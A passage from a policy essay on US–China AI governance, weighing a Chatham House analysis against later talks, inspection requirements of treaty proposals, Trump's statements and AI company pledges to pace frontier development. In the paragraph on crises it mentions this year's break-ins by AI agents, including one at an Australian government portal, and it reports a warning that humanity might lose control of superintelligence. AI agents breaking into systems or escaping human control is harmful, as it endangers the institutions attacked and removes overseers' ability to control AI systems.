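Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in a 2026 analysis that enforceable agreements are "politically untenable for both countries at present". It said that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

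According to the analysis, effective governance is likely to come, if at all, after a crisis has made inaction clearly worse than coordination. By the same account, countries that can't agree on basic facts about AI will struggle to agree on whether anyone has broken a rule.

The American half of Chatham House's argument leaves out what the United States could gain from Chinese restraint. An American law can't reduce the danger from models trained in China, and Bessent himself called those models dangerous after the Shenzhen meeting. A government with that view might be expected to offer China something in return for restraint. Bessent instead concluded that American laboratories should stay at the frontier and build defences, which supports Chatham House's reading of current policy.

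China's objection to inspections depends on what inspectors would need to see. The objection is a serious problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which requires audits of the models. MIRI's draft requires physical access to chips, and inspectors would also check training methods, so China might object to that too. A compute reporting rule requires much less access, because a regulator can check the size of a training run without inspecting the model. China allows IAEA inspectors into some of its civil nuclear sites, so it doesn't reject outside inspection in every sensitive industry. Those inspections don't cover its weapons programme, though, and China may regard frontier AI as closer to weapons than to power stations.

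The two governments are now talking to each other, so the analysis is out of date where it describes talks on global AI governance as being at a standstill. Trump told Fox News that both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, super intelligence. The statements are consistent if he would accept an understanding with Xi but not an international body with power over American companies. That position would rule out most of the inspection and enforcement in the four proposals.

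The prediction about a crisis is harder to judge. This year's break-ins by AI agents, including one at an Australian government portal, were serious enough to attract worldwide attention. Governments have since agreed to an incident channel, but not to a limit. Agreeing to a limit may take a much worse incident, or a crisis may make each government more anxious to win. In the RAND model, an incident helps only if it raises the expected harm c more than the value of being first.

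The best evidence against Chatham House's view comes from the AI companies, which it expects to resist costly rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the call.

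The companies have committed to the less burdensome measure first and made the more burdensome one conditional on what others do, the order the running example recommends to governments. Their statements could also affect how much compensation an agreement would require. An American negotiator who asked for compensation for slowing down would have to explain why the heads of leading American developers had asked to slow down anyway.

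But the industry is divided. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. VOA reports, though, that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned on 22 November that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Chief executives who publicly support a coordinated slowdown also give up nothing until the others agree to it.

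American companies also can't coordinate the pace on their own. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If American developers slowed down together, they would use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.
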